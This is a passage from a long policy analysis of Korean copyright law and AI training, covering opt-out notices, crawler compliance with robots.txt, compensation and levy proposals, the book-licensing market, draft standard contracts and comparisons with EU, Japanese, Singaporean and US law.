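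The letter's signatories are not entirely consistent on this. They wrote that litigation costs and uncertainty discourage investment, but then recommended leaving the law to be clarified through litigation. They can reasonably reply that a bad exception would do more damage than a few years of doubt, but they would then be accepting that the doubt exists and does some harm.

### Relying on guidance

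Guidelines are quicker to produce than a court judgment and easier to correct. Culture Minister Choi Hwiyoung promised to update the guidelines as courts rule and technology changes, according to Shin & Kim. An obvious improvement would be to add the example of a general-purpose chatbot trained on news, and to explain how the legal analysis changes if the developer blocks it from answering questions about current events.

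The government has supported the guidelines with mediation. By October 2026, the Korea Copyright Commission was running a specialist panel for AI disputes, ZDNet Korea (2026) reported in *저작권위 "AI 시대 기준 정비…창작자 권익 보호 강화 필요"*. Mediation could suit a poet and a small developer who both want to avoid court, but their settlement would bind nobody else, so even a busy panel would do little to clarify the law.

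Guidance has no legal force, so developers still bear the risk of misjudging what the law allows, and creators still have to sue. The guidance's main value is helping people avoid obviously bad projects. A start-up planning to sell summaries of crawled articles now has a good reason to drop the idea or negotiate first.

### Writing a new exception

If the National Assembly allowed all training on publicly available works without conditions, developers would know that training is legal, but creators such as songwriters would bear the loss instead. Opponents would also object that such a law breaks Korea's treaty obligations. The Council did not propose this in its final plan, which sets several conditions.

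Each of those conditions raises a new legal question. A court would have to decide whether a web novel without a collective licence has a market, whether a refusal on one website covers copies on another, and which commercial models serve the public interest. Stephens argues that the Council's proposal would not remove the uncertainty it was meant to address. That is largely right for commercial developers, at least for several years. The National Assembly added the fair use article to the Act in 2011, and no court has yet ruled on how it applies to AI training.

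Some exceptions could be clearer than others. The Assembly could allow non-commercial researchers to copy works they can lawfully access, if they neither publish the copies nor give the trained model to a business. This would mostly confirm what the university in the example can already do, and would take little income from creators. Universities would not have to ask a lawyer about four factors before each project. The exception would not help the start-ups that the industry bodies spoke for, so they would have good reason to find it inadequate.

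The government should wait for the February judgment on commercial training, but not for the Supreme Court. The ministry's bill was already overdue in December 2026, so another two months would do developers very little harm. If the judges rule on fair use, legislators will know which part of the law needs changing. If they decide the case on Naver's contracts, the government will know that the first lawsuit cannot settle the question, and the argument for waiting several more years will be much weaker.

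## Whether refusal notices and later payment can work

For works without a market, the Council wants owners to be able to refuse AI training and developers to share revenue later with owners who did not refuse. Owners already have several ways to refuse, and the training crawlers of the best-known AI companies mostly follow the most common one. Later payment is harder because an owner who cannot show that a developer used a work has no basis for a claim.

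### Three ways to refuse

The most common refusal notice is an entry in robots.txt, a website file that lists the pages crawlers should skip. An entry can single out one crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. The format dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. Entries are only requests, and *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for attaching payment terms to such notices, points out that nothing on the server enforces them.

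A creator can instead put the refusal inside the work's file. A photographer, for example, can record it in the metadata that also holds the caption and the photographer's name. Another option is a central registry that lists works whose owners have refused. According to Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, the European Commission has studied a registry that would recognise works by their "fingerprint", a code computed from the content.

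| Method | Who controls it | Does it follow copies posted elsewhere? | Works collected before the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The website's operator or hosting platform | No | No effect on stored copies |
| Tag in a file | Whoever makes or edits the file | Only if the tag stays in the copy | No effect, since older copies lack the tag |
| Fingerprint registry | The owner who registers, under the registry's rules | Yes, if the software recognises the copy | A developer can check its stored data before the next training run |

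None of these methods takes a work out of a model that has already learned from it.

In May 2025, the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) compared the available methods of refusal in *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective*. The study's executive briefing reports that rights holders and others generally see robots.txt as a stopgap. The file distinguishes poorly between different works and different uses. It also depends on the website's manager and on crawlers being accurately identified. The office found that none of the methods it examined could enforce a refusal, and suggested that public authorities could run linked databases of refusals.

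If a reader types out a poem on a blog, neither robots.txt nor a tag would help the poet. A registry could identify the copy if the fingerprint still matches despite a typing error or a missing line. Of the three, a registry would therefore probably be the most help to the creators the sixteen groups expected an opt-out to harm.

A registry has to stay open, and developers have to consult it. Keller (2026) reports in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* that the operator of one private registry, Do Not Train, apparently ceased operations in the summer of 2025, and the registry closed too. A public body such as the Korea Copyright Commission would be a safer host, but foreign developers would still need a reason to check a Korean list. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported a similar doubt about the European registry, whose value would depend on recognition across platforms, which existing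 tools have struggled to achieve.

### Who sets the notice

Few website owners set a refusal themselves. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Depending on the country, 0.7% to 3.8% of them carried a refusal of AI training. When a web-shop company had switched the refusal on for its customers, 60% to 95% of their sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% when customers had to switch it on themselves. One e-commerce platform, Shoptet, accounted for more than two thirds of the refusals Lawenda found among the Czech and Slovak sites.

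The Council promised Korean owners an easy tool for refusing, but on these figures the default matters far more than how easy the tool is to use. Few owners will refuse if Korean platforms allow training by default, however good the tool is. A default of refusal will close most of the platforms' content to developers, including content whose owners don't mind it being used for training.

Few refusals would not prove either that owners agree to training or that they find refusing too difficult. Some small businesses want AI assistants to find them, and Lawenda measured websites without surveying their owners. Popular sites were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to refuse as the rest. This fits the sixteen groups' warning that an opt-out favours those with money and technical staff, but popular sites may also refuse more often because they have more to lose.

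A writer with a blog on Naver cannot edit the site's robots.txt, so Naver controls the default setting for crawlers. Naver may have an interest in that setting because it also trains its own models, and it needs no crawler to reach posts on its own servers. A Korean opt-out would have to bind platforms as well as outside crawlers, and an author's own refusal would have to override the platform's setting.

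Owners who do refuse often fail to block some of the crawlers that copy their work. A developer can take web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive, without visiting the original sites. Lawenda found that among sites that refused particular AI crawlers by name, only 18% (in Hungary) to 53% (in Poland) also blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Between 20% and 42% named the crawlers of just one company. A Korean notice should therefore let an owner refuse a use, such as training, without having to track crawlers' names.

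But people have not agreed on how to describe those uses. A newspaper may want to appear in search results but not in training data or AI-written summaries. Keller, who helps edit a draft international vocabulary for such choices, reports that its working group could not agree on several central terms. By the end of 2025 the group's chairs had cut the draft to two categories, one for training large general-purpose models and one for traditional search. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had meanwhile introduced three signals of its own, for search, AI input and AI training.

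This matters legally wherever a refusal counts only if software can act on it, as a German appeal court has held. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* argues that software cannot act on refusals reliably at scale without shared terms. Korea would do better to adopt a format that crawlers already read than to invent a new one.

### Whether crawlers obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obeyed the robots.txt file on a busy website run by their university. They made the file stricter every two weeks, and the last version told most crawlers to stay out entirely. They then calculated what share of each crawler's requests went to robots.txt itself, the only file it was still supposed to fetch.

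In one test, 15 of 47 crawlers never checked robots.txt. GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot scored 100%, PerplexityBot 20% and ByteDance's Bytespider 3%. Apple's Applebot scored 4%, even though Apple had promised to respect the file.

The results come from one site in early 2025, and companies may have changed their crawlers since. Some of the visits that ignored robots.txt may also have come from crawlers using another company's name. But *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises earlier research that found major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt, which matches the good scores for GPTBot and ClaudeBot. A refusal therefore protects decently against some of the largest developers but poorly against many others. It protects least against crawlers that hide their identity, which an owner would struggle to link to any company.

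Refusing training also does not settle what happens when a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question about today's news. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these fetches because a person started them, while Anthropic says its bots respect the file, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026). On Cloudflare's network, such fetches grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

Losing readers to AI summaries could be a bigger problem for a newspaper than AI training on its articles. One study cited in *terms.txt* found that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did. A no-training notice like the one the Council proposed would not bring those readers back.

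### Proving that a developer used a work

A system of later payment first needs proof that a developer used the work, then a price, someone to pay it and a way to find the owner. 염 argues that establishing which works went into a model is fairly simple if its developer publishes the training data, as the Swiss developers of the model Apertus did. Otherwise, the owner has to work backwards from the model's output, which 염 considers close to impossible because the output reflects patterns from a vast number of works.

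The bulk orders that the bookseller Kyobo refused to fill show how little copyright owners can find out for themselves. The orders, for single copies of many Korean titles, began in early 2026. 천 reported that other online booksellers received similar enquiries, but these led to no sales.

The orders are weak evidence that anyone trained AI on the books. A foreign research library might also want one copy of everything, and a company planning to scan the books could have bought them from a less suspicious seller. The Korean Publishers Association had only started its survey of bookshops, distributors and publishers by late October. A full count would show how many books the buyers obtained, but the association would need the buyers' records to learn whether anyone trained on them.

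The orders also show a gap in the opt-out, because someone who buys a printed novel and scans it never sees the publisher's robots.txt. A registry could cover the scanned text, but only if the buyer chose to check it. Kyobo's refusal protected these books more than any website notice could have, but the shop rather than the authors made that decision.

### What weak detection does to the price

In an example with invented numbers, a work is worth 100 to a developer, and licensing it costs its author 20 because the finished model reduces the author's sales. If the author can refuse and the developer respects the refusal, any price they agree on will fall between 20 and 100. Splitting the gain equally would give a price of 60.

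Suppose instead that the developer can use the work first and owes 60 if the author finds out. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected payment is 0.10 × 60 = 6. The author still loses 20 in sales, so is 14 worse off on average. A developer that cares only about money will offer at most 6 for a licence, and the author will not accept less than 20, so they make no deal.

Compulsory disclosure changes the result by raising the chance of detection:

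| Rule | Chance of detection | Expected payment | Author's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 10% | 6 | −14 |
| General outline of the data | 20% | 12 | −8 |
| List of every work | 95% | 57 | +37 |

With a payment of 60, the chance of detection must be at least one in three for the author to break even. The Council suggested that developers keep their training data and outline its contents. A novelist would learn little from an outline that mentions "Korean novels". The duty to keep the data could be more useful than the outline if a court or public body could search the data for a particular title.

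A dishonest developer could leave the work off its list. If the chance of detecting an omission were still 10%, a developer caught hiding a work would have to owe more than 600 in total before listing it became cheaper. So a disclosure law needs a penalty far above the ordinary fee.

The example is unfair to later payment in one respect, because it assumes that the developer respects a refusal. A developer that ignored one would face the same 10% chance of detection, and if a court awarded only 60, its expected payment would again be 6. The sixteen groups therefore need disclosure as much as the Council does. The advantage of their rule is that a developer that trains without required permission has broken the law, so a court can order it to stop or to pay more than the ordinary fee. Under "use first, compensate later", the developer would owe only the fee.

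Disclosure also cannot replace the right to refuse. Even if every developer published a perfect list of the works it used, an author who would have insisted on 90 would get 60, and so would an author who never wanted to license the work.

### Who would pay, and how much

염's two-part compensation model, a 2026 academic proposal, is one of the more detailed Korean answers to how much copyright owners should be paid and who should pay them. Under the first part, AI training would be lawful, but owners could claim compensation, much as landowners can when the state takes their land for a public purpose. The sixteen groups had accused the government of expropriating creators, and 염 in effect accepts that comparison and asks for the compensation that comes with expropriation.

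The amount would depend on the kind of work:

- Developers would pay nothing for works out of copyright, openly licensed works, public-sector works and works whose creators had donated them for training.
- They would pay a minimum amount for ordinary protected material on the web, such as blog posts, news articles and online novels. Each website or platform would negotiate a total, and an algorithm would estimate every owner's share.
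- They would negotiate individually for bestsellers, specialist books and paid databases. Owners of ordinary web material who firmly objected to training could also move into this group.

Broadcasters and newspapers would do worse under this scheme than under the Council's plan, under which developers would have to negotiate before using news. Bloggers could do better, since the Council left their payment vague. But they would depend on the platform to bargain well and on the algorithm to divide the money fairly. Errors in the algorithm's estimates would be hard to challenge, because bloggers could not see how much any one post had contributed to the model.

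The second part is a levy on AI companies' income from subscriptions and from selling other businesses access to their models. It would last as long as a model earned money. 염 would place it outside copyright law, as a contribution to the creative sector, with relief for start-ups. This avoids the problem of proof, because a company would owe the levy whichever works it had used.

However, the levy would loosen the link between a work and its payment. A novelist whose books had improved a model might receive nothing while the money went to film grants. 염 sets no rate, so nobody can yet say whether the levy would replace a meaningful part of creators' lost income. App stores could deduct it from foreign companies' sales, as 염 suggests, but those companies could avoid the deduction by selling subscriptions through their own websites.

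Some creators might also have to pay. 염 would consider charging people who sell AI-made novels, comics or images, with exemptions for non-commercial use. If lawmakers extended the charge to music, it could apply to many of the songwriters in KOMCA's survey, nearly half of whom had already used AI.

I think the levy is a reasonable way to support creative work in general, but a poor substitute for paying the owners of works that a developer is known to have used.

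### Works with no reachable owner

Even a developer that wants to pay may not know whom to pay. Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO's Metadata Mapping Study* reports that ownership information in Europe is spread across public and private databases that do not work well together, which makes licensing more expensive. Music, publishing and film each use their own systems (European IP Helpdesk, 2026). The EUIPO is developing a service called CopyrightView to connect the existing databases without replacing them. Later payment in Korea would need something similar, since money would accumulate undistributed if its owners could not be identified.

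Korea already has a licence for works whose owner nobody can find. Under Article 50 of the Copyright Act, a person who has made considerable efforts to find the owner of a published work, and failed, can ask the culture minister for approval to use it. The applicant must pay compensation, at a rate based on the minister's standards, before using the work. The licence excludes works by foreigners.

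Article 50 is almost the reverse of "use first, compensate later". The application records the use, the minister's standards determine the price, and the applicant pays it, so the money is available if the owner appears. On these points Article 50 is better designed than either the Council's plan or 염's model. Its weakness is that someone must search for the owner of each work. This is manageable for a film-maker who needs one old photograph, but a developer that spent ten minutes on each of ten million forum posts would need more than 800 years of full-time work.

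The case for an opt-out is strong for posts whose authors nobody can reach. The right to refuse lets authors sell permission or keep their work out of a model. These authors cannot sell permission, and they may not care about keeping their posts out of a model. Those who do care can still opt out.

The best objection is that developers would have little reason to look for owners. When an anonymous blogger copies out someone else's poem, the poet may still be easy to find. A rule for unreachable owners should therefore require developers to check registries and the catalogues of collective management organisations first. Software can check millions of works at once, though it will miss some.

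Public lists would help with the rest. According to Global Legal Post's *EUIPO outlines details of European ‘copyright home’ in report on Gen AI*, the EUIPO has managed a database of works with no traceable owner since 2012 and a portal for works no longer on sale since 2019. Korea could extend Article 50 in a similar way. A developer would apply to use a whole collection, publish a searchable list of its contents for several months, and remove anything an owner claimed. The developer would also keep its training records, so an owner who appeared later could prove the use and be paid.

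A licence for works whose owners cannot be reached would cover much less than the Council's category of works without a market, because a blogger who posts an e-mail address can be reached.

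## Whether licensing can supply the data developers need

Developers would still have to negotiate with every owner who can be reached, even if a licence covered the works of those who cannot. Creators' organisations say a market will supply the data if the law preserves their right to refuse. Developers say a market cannot supply it at the scale or price they need. Evidence from Korean publishing suggests there are willing sellers, but small developers could not afford many of their books. Nobody is offering to license most of what people post online.

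### What a book costs

The Korean Publishers Association was due to open AI PubData, a platform for selling books as training data, on 14 December 2026. About 300 publishers have agreed to take part, according to *Platform for trading AI training books to open next week* (Park, 2026). Developers have to choose titles, submit a plan for how they will use them, and then negotiate a price with each publisher, rather than buy directly from the site. Five partner companies will convert the books into training data.

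The association recommends charging at least 30 times a book's retail price. An association official told Park that books sold through Google for AI training currently bring in about 15 times retail on average. The association's own sales of books for training totaled 1.5 billion won (about US$1.1 million) in 2025 and had reached roughly the same amount by early December 2026.

Publishers made these sales without a new copyright exception and before any Korean court had ruled on AI training. That supports the claim by IMPF and the other signatories of the May 2026 letter that voluntary licensing can develop under existing law. But the market is very small. The book in Park's example retails for 21,090 won, and at 15 times that price, 1.5 billion won would pay for about 4,700 books.

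Overseas buyers want far more than that. Lee (2026), in *Publishers seek safeguards over suspected AI book-buying spree*, reports that ten foreign companies each asked the bookseller Kyobo for about 100,000 titles. If every book cost 21,090 won, the bills would be:

| Number of books | At retail price | At 15 times retail | At 30 times retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,090 won | 316,000 won | 633,000 won |
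| 100,000 | 2.1 billion won | 32 billion won | 63 billion won |
| 410,000 | 8.6 billion won | 130 billion won | 259 billion won |

Google could pay 63 billion won (about US$48 million) if it thought the books were worth it, but a start-up with a dozen staff could not, and halving the price would make little difference. Publishers could offer small firms a discount or take a share of later revenue instead, but a discount would fall below the minimum price the association recommends. The Fair Trade Commission might also look into a trade association that recommends a minimum price to competing sellers.

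It is too early to say whether 30 times retail is a realistic price or a starting point for negotiation. Retail price is also a poor guide to a book's value as training data, since an expensive art book may contain very little text. In November 2025 the National Assembly Research Service urged the government to help establish ways of calculating compensation, according to MLex's *South Korea parliamentary agency urges government to ease AI copyright conflicts* (2025). Developers and publishers would both benefit from a method with a sounder basis than a multiple of the cover price.

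### Buying a copy and scanning it

A developer can avoid the licence fee by buying an ordinary copy of a book and scanning it. Kyobo refused to supply books for this, but other sellers evidently supplied them. KORIT reported in November that overseas AI companies had signed supply contracts with Korean book distributors and bought an estimated 166 tonnes of books, or about 410,000 volumes. The American company Anthropic bought a further 80 tonnes, according to *アンソロピックが購入した韓国語の書籍、さらに80トンあった* in the Japanese edition of the Seoul newspaper JoongAng Ilbo (中央日報). The two amounts may overlap.

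This is much stronger evidence than the refused orders. The 410,000 figure is only an estimate, and it appeared in an article based on an announcement by AIWORKS, which has an interest in licensing because it will process books for the publishers' association. But even if the true number were a quarter of that, foreign developers would have bought about twenty times as many books as the association's yearly sales would cover at Google's average price.

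The newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in October that it is unclear whether Korean copyright law forbids scanning lawfully bought books for AI training. The Culture Ministry's textbook example suggests that such scanning is not allowed, but a foreign company may scan the books abroad.

The legal risk limits what a developer will pay for a licence. Suppose a book costs 20,000 won, scanning it costs another 5,000, and a court that found infringement would award 600,000, the publishers' recommended price. If the developer thinks it has a 10% chance of having to pay that award, using the scanned copy without a licence costs it an average of 85,000 won (20,000 + 5,000 + 60,000). A licence at 15 times the retail price costs 300,000. With these invented numbers, the licence is cheaper only if the chance of having to pay the award is above about 46%.

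Google's purchases suggest that some buyers put the risk above 10%, or are paying for something besides legal safety. A publisher can supply a clean digital file, while a scan contains recognition errors that someone has to find. A large company may also want to avoid a public dispute with Korean authors.

If a court ruled that scanning a purchased book was fair use, the price of a licence could fall towards the cost of a second-hand copy plus the value of a clean file. A ruling for the publishers would raise the price, but only if they could detect the scanning.

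### Deals in music and news

Abroad, some of the biggest music companies have moved from suing AI developers to licensing music to them. The AI music company Suno released its v6 model on 9 September 2026 and says it used licensed material from Warner Music Group, BMG and the distributor Believe to develop it, as Pyo reported. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno. In August, all three major record companies invested in Stability AI, which says it trains its music models on licensed data.

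These deals are evidence against the claim that licensing cannot support a commercial music model, although Suno's statement does not show that v6 was trained only on licensed songs. The deals also depend on the concentration of the record industry, which lets a developer license a large share of the world's commercial recordings from a few companies. Developers cannot license the world's blogs that way because the rights are spread across too many owners.

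In Korea, KOMCA could offer something similar for words and melodies. It would then have to divide the money among its members, which AI has already complicated. Pyo reports that 29 composers submitted more than 200 songs each to KOMCA in 2024, and that the state audit board found signs of generative AI in about 5,200 of those songs. If KOMCA split a training fee equally among registered songs, the people who had generated the most songs would collect the most. Dividing the fee by how often listeners play each song would avoid this, but songwriters would learn little about which songs had helped the model.

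Naver's news content agreements with the broadcasters are in dispute. The broadcasters' claim of up to 47.7 billion won is based on the losses they allege, so it is a poor guide to what a willing buyer would pay.

### The global market figures

IMPF and the other signatories wrote that licensing markets for AI training are "already flourishing". They put the global market at US$2.62 billion in 2024 and said it would reach US$18.5 billion in 2034.

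Neither number measures the market for licensing creative work alone. The signatories took both from a press release for a commercial report on AI training datasets, and described the whole dataset market as "the licensing market". That market also includes street photographs that workers have labelled for driverless cars and speech that a company has paid people to record, and growth in those sales would bring Korean novelists no income.

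The forecast also does not match the growth rate the letter gives. Ten years at 20.38% would turn US$2.62 billion into about US$16.7 billion, not US$18.5 billion, though the rate may apply to only part of the decade. A ten-year forecast for such a new industry is mostly guesswork, and the Korean publishers' 1.5 billion won is better evidence for Korean policy because people actually paid it.

The signatories' argument about quality is better. They say developers buy licences partly to build more reliable datasets. This is plausible for edited books and professional recordings, and a developer might accept far less text if it were better.

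### The draft standard contracts

On 23 November 2026 the Culture Ministry published drafts of two standard contracts for AI training, one for licensing a work and one for transferring its copyright. ZDNet Korea reported that the ministry's four existing standard contracts for licences and transfers did not cover training deals well. The ministry had commissioned the law firm Shin & Kim in May to draft new ones, with advice from rights holders, AI developers and data traders.

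The ministry gave people less than three days to send questions before a 90-minute hearing on 26 November, which is very little time for an association to consult thousands of members. People could also ask questions on the day. Choi Young-jin, the ministry's copyright policy director, said the contracts would be a foundation for creators and the AI industry to grow together. The ministry plans to issue the final versions by the end of the year, three months later than it first promised.

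ZDNet Korea's announcement of the hearing does not give the contracts' terms. The most important are those that set a training licence apart from permission to print a book or broadcast a song. For example, a publisher might license 1,000 books to a developer for three years, and the developer might finish training a model in the first year.

- **Scope:** The contract has to say whether the developer may use the books for one model or for every later version. It also has to say whether the developer may have the first model write summaries of the books and train a second model on those. Without such a clause, the publisher might sell the books once and find their contents in a whole family of models.
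- **Duration:** If the developer can keep selling the model after three years, the licence is in practice permanent for that model. If it cannot, it may have to withdraw a product that learned from millions of other works too.
- **Payment:** A flat fee is easy to check, but leaves the publisher with nothing more if the model succeeds. A share of revenue costs a start-up less at the beginning, but the publisher then has to trust the developer's accounts.
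- **Deletion and retraining:** The developer can delete its stored copies when the licence ends. Taking the books' influence out of the model reliably would mean training it again without them, which could cost far more than the licence.

A workable standard licence would let the developer keep the finished model but require it to delete the files and pay again before training a successor on the same books. Publishers might object that the first model could keep earning money for years. A higher initial fee or a continuing royalty would address that objection and cost less than compulsory retraining.

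The transfer contract deserves more suspicion than a license because a writer who signs it can no longer refuse the next developer or charge it more. Large rights holders can protect their own interests, but a young illustrator may sign whatever form a client presents, particularly one with the ministry's name on it. The ministry could reduce this risk by limiting the transfer to AI training and having the right return to the creator after a fixed period.

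In June, the Electronic Times reported that the government would also help launch liability insurance for companies whose AI infringes copyright, and help companies buy it. The effect on licensing would depend on the premiums. If insurers charged the same for licensed and unlicensed data, a developer might buy insurance instead of licences. A discount for licensed data would give developers a reason to pay creators.

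The government could also become an important customer, since it is backing Korean foundation models that need Korean text. The publishers' agreement with AIWORKS provides for joint bids for public AI data projects, KORIT reported. But Park reports that the publishers' association moved up the planned 2027 opening of its platform partly because government funding had become hard to secure. It would be odd for the government to argue that the licensing market is too slow while leaving publishers to build it without help.

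### Clearing a million works

Industry bodies complain that small firms cannot ask permission for each work, and simple arithmetic supports this. If a developer wants a million works and spends 30 minutes clearing each one, the task takes 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year, not counting payments to owners.

Suppose 40 organisations represent all the copyright owners, and negotiating a contract with each takes 200 hours. The total is 8,000 hours, or four person-years. A small company would find that expensive, but an industry association could negotiate the contracts once for all its members.

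The labour saved depends on what share of the works the organisations represent. If they represent 90%, the developer still has to clear the other 100,000 works one by one, which takes 25 person-years, about six times the work needed for the 90%.

The thirty-minute estimate may be too high, because software can send a million requests quickly and an owner can accept a standard offer with a click. Automation helps much less when the owner ignores the request or wants to negotiate.

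The cost of clearing rights also matters more for some works than for others. If staff cost 25,000 won an hour, the half hour needed to clear one work costs 12,500 won. That is about 2% of the publishers' recommended price for Park's example book, so the main obstacle to licensing books is the price itself. But if a forum post is worth less than one won to a developer, clearing it costs far more than it is worth.

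Books also could not supply as much data as the Council wants. One of its task forces is looking for more than a trillion tokens. If a book yields about 100,000 tokens, a trillion would take ten million books, a hundred times as many titles as each foreign company requested from Kyobo. The target includes images, sound and specialist data, so books need not meet it alone. But a developer that needs that much text will have to take most of it from the web.

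### Works outside every catalogue

Collective management organisations do not cover most forum posts, product reviews, blogs, amateur photographs and home videos, whose makers have never had a reason to join one. They also do not cover the work of professionals who have chosen to stay independent, such as some web novelists.

AI PubData will not fill these gaps. It covers only the participating publishers' catalogues, and developers have to negotiate with each publisher, so it is closer to a marketplace than a collective licence. A publisher may also lack the right to license a book for training if its contract with the author covers only printed and electronic editions, in which case someone would have to get permission from the author or the author's heirs.

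Even where a licensing organisation exists, partial coverage leaves developers without some of the rights they need. A television drama, for example, may combine a script, performances, music and footage with different owners. A developer that has licences from all but one owner still cannot safely use the drama.

Online platforms could license work from many of the creators whom collective organisations do not represent. A web-novel platform already pays its authors for episodes, so it could ask each of them whether to license their work for training and add the fee to those payments. A blog host could do the same with an opt-in setting. Each blogger would earn very little, and some platforms would rather keep the data for their own models. But a platform could include a million willing authors in one contract, which a start-up could not do by writing to them individually.

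## What the law of other countries shows

Both sides in Korea cite other governments' choices between licences and exceptions as a world trend. The sixteen groups accused the Council of presenting a few exceptional cases as the norm. Those cases include Japan, Singapore and the 27 member states of the European Union, where commercial developers can generally train on works without permission. Britain and Australia considered a similar rule and decided against it, while American courts are still deciding what fair use allows.

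| Place | May a company train without permission? | Can the owner refuse? | Must the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Generally yes | Yes, by a notice that software can read | No |
| Japan | Yes, unless it would unreasonably harm the owner | Not by a notice alone | No |
| Singapore | Yes, if it has lawful access | No | No |
| United States | Only if the training is fair use | Only if the training is not fair use | Only if the training is not fair use |
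| Britain and Australia | No, if the copying happens there | Yes | Yes, the licence price |
| India (2025 proposal) | Yes | No | Yes, at an official rate |

### The European exception and the duty to disclose

The EU adopted two copyright exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Jensen (2026) explains them in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, a report for the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU). One is for research and cultural institutions. The other, Article 4 of the copyright directive, is open to anyone, including companies. It lets a developer mine, without payment, any work it can lawfully access, unless the owner has expressly refused in an appropriate way, such as through a machine-readable notice on a website.

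The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that make general-purpose models to identify and respect copyright holders' refusals under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. This requirement would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training, although critics argue that legislators in 2019 were not thinking of chatbots. The French lawmaker Maurel (2026), in *présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d’intelligence artificielle*, accepts that the Act seems to confirm that Article 4 applies to training, but wants Europe to return to prior permission. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, also holds that the exception covers training, according to the think tank CEPA.

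On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, that the text and data mining (TDM) exception generally permits developers to train large language models on protected works for free, according to the court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). The case began when Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's use of news articles.

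The opinion does not bind the judges. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) also thought they should not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He warned that some of his views on such hypothetical points were provisional. Maurel expected a judgment in early 2027 but assumed there would be an opinion by September, so the judgment could come later.

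Szpunar was stricter about a chatbot's answers. In his view, a chatbot that fetches an article can infringe the publisher's rights by bypassing a paywall, or by reusing the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, adds that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly allow chatbots to reuse them. Jensen reports that a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models memorised song lyrics and its chatbot reproduced them, and that the TDM exception did not excuse this. If Korea adopted an exception, the National Assembly could likewise leave KOMCA free to sue over a model that reproduces its members' lyrics.

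Since August 2025, Europe has required AI developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using an official template that asks for the largest scraped websites rather than a list of works. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply and, in serious cases, restrict its model, but no ban is automatic. When the Asia Business Daily made the groups' case in January 2026, it stressed this duty and left out the exception. It also overstated the duty, writing that developers had to disclose detailed sources of their training data and that Europe completely barred AI without such transparency.

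European rights holders are unhappy with the template. News Media Europe, a publishers' group, called it "alarmingly superficial" because a rights holder could not use it to check whether a developer had copied a particular work.

A bill proposed by French senators would presume that a developer had used a work whenever the evidence made this likely, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. The Senate passed it, and the National Assembly's culture committee approved it without changes in June 2026, Maurel reports. A presumption like this would lighten the burden of proof that fifteen Korean organisations complained about in May 2025. But an owner who never opted out could still lose the case after proving use, because the use could be legal as long as Article 4 covers training.

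### Japan and Singapore

Japan's exception is broader than Europe's because it has no opt-out. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work as far as necessary for purposes, such as data analysis, that do not involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. A company that copies a million novels to train a translation model therefore normally needs no permission and owes no payment.

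The article does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests, given the kind of work and the way the developer uses it. The usual example is a database sold for data analysis, because a developer that copied it without paying would be taking what the owner sells.

The Asia Business Daily treated Japan's 2024 guidance as a change of course because it said that developers may not train in ways that unfairly harm creators. But that limit had been in the statute since 2019. A government advisory committee wrote the guidance to explain the law, and it has no binding force of its own. It explained two points that matter to creators:

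- The exception does not cover a developer that trains a model in order to reproduce the creative expression of particular works, such as one illustrator's drawings. Imitating only the illustrator's style is generally allowed, because copyright does not protect style.
- A website's refusal of crawlers does not by itself end the exception. But if there are signs that the owner plans to sell the site's contents as a database for analysis, a developer that gets round the block will probably fall outside it.

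The guidance mainly clarified limits that Japanese law already had and did not introduce a general duty to ask permission or to pay, so Japan is poor evidence that a government can easily tighten a permissive law. Japan's protection for owners who sell, or are preparing to sell, data for analysis is still a useful idea for Korean lawmakers. It is a narrower version of the Council's rule for works with a market.

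Singapore's law is more permissive still. Section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 allows businesses as well as researchers to copy works for "computational data analysis", which includes using them to improve a computer program. The developer must have lawful access to the works, so it cannot bypass a paywall, and it cannot use the copies for any other purpose. Copyright owners cannot exclude the exception by contract, so a website's terms cannot override it by forbidding AI training.

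Neither country requires the payment that the Council promised in December 2025, and neither offers a general opt-out. On both points, even the Council's first draft was more favorable to creators than the law in Korea's two most permissive Asian competitors. This supports the start-ups' complaint that a Japanese rival has more legal certainty, but it does not show that the certainty produced better models. Japan has had its exception since 2019, and the strongest models still come from the United States and China.

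### American rulings on training

American and Korean judges weigh the same four fair use factors, so a Korean court could borrow most easily from US rulings. Two federal judges in California ruled on generative AI within days of each other in June 2025. Both called the training highly transformative and found for the developer, but they disagreed about market harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use. The judge also held that Anthropic could tear the bindings off printed books it had bought, scan the pages and keep searchable files. The judge rejected the authors' complaint that the model would flood the market with competing books, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write.

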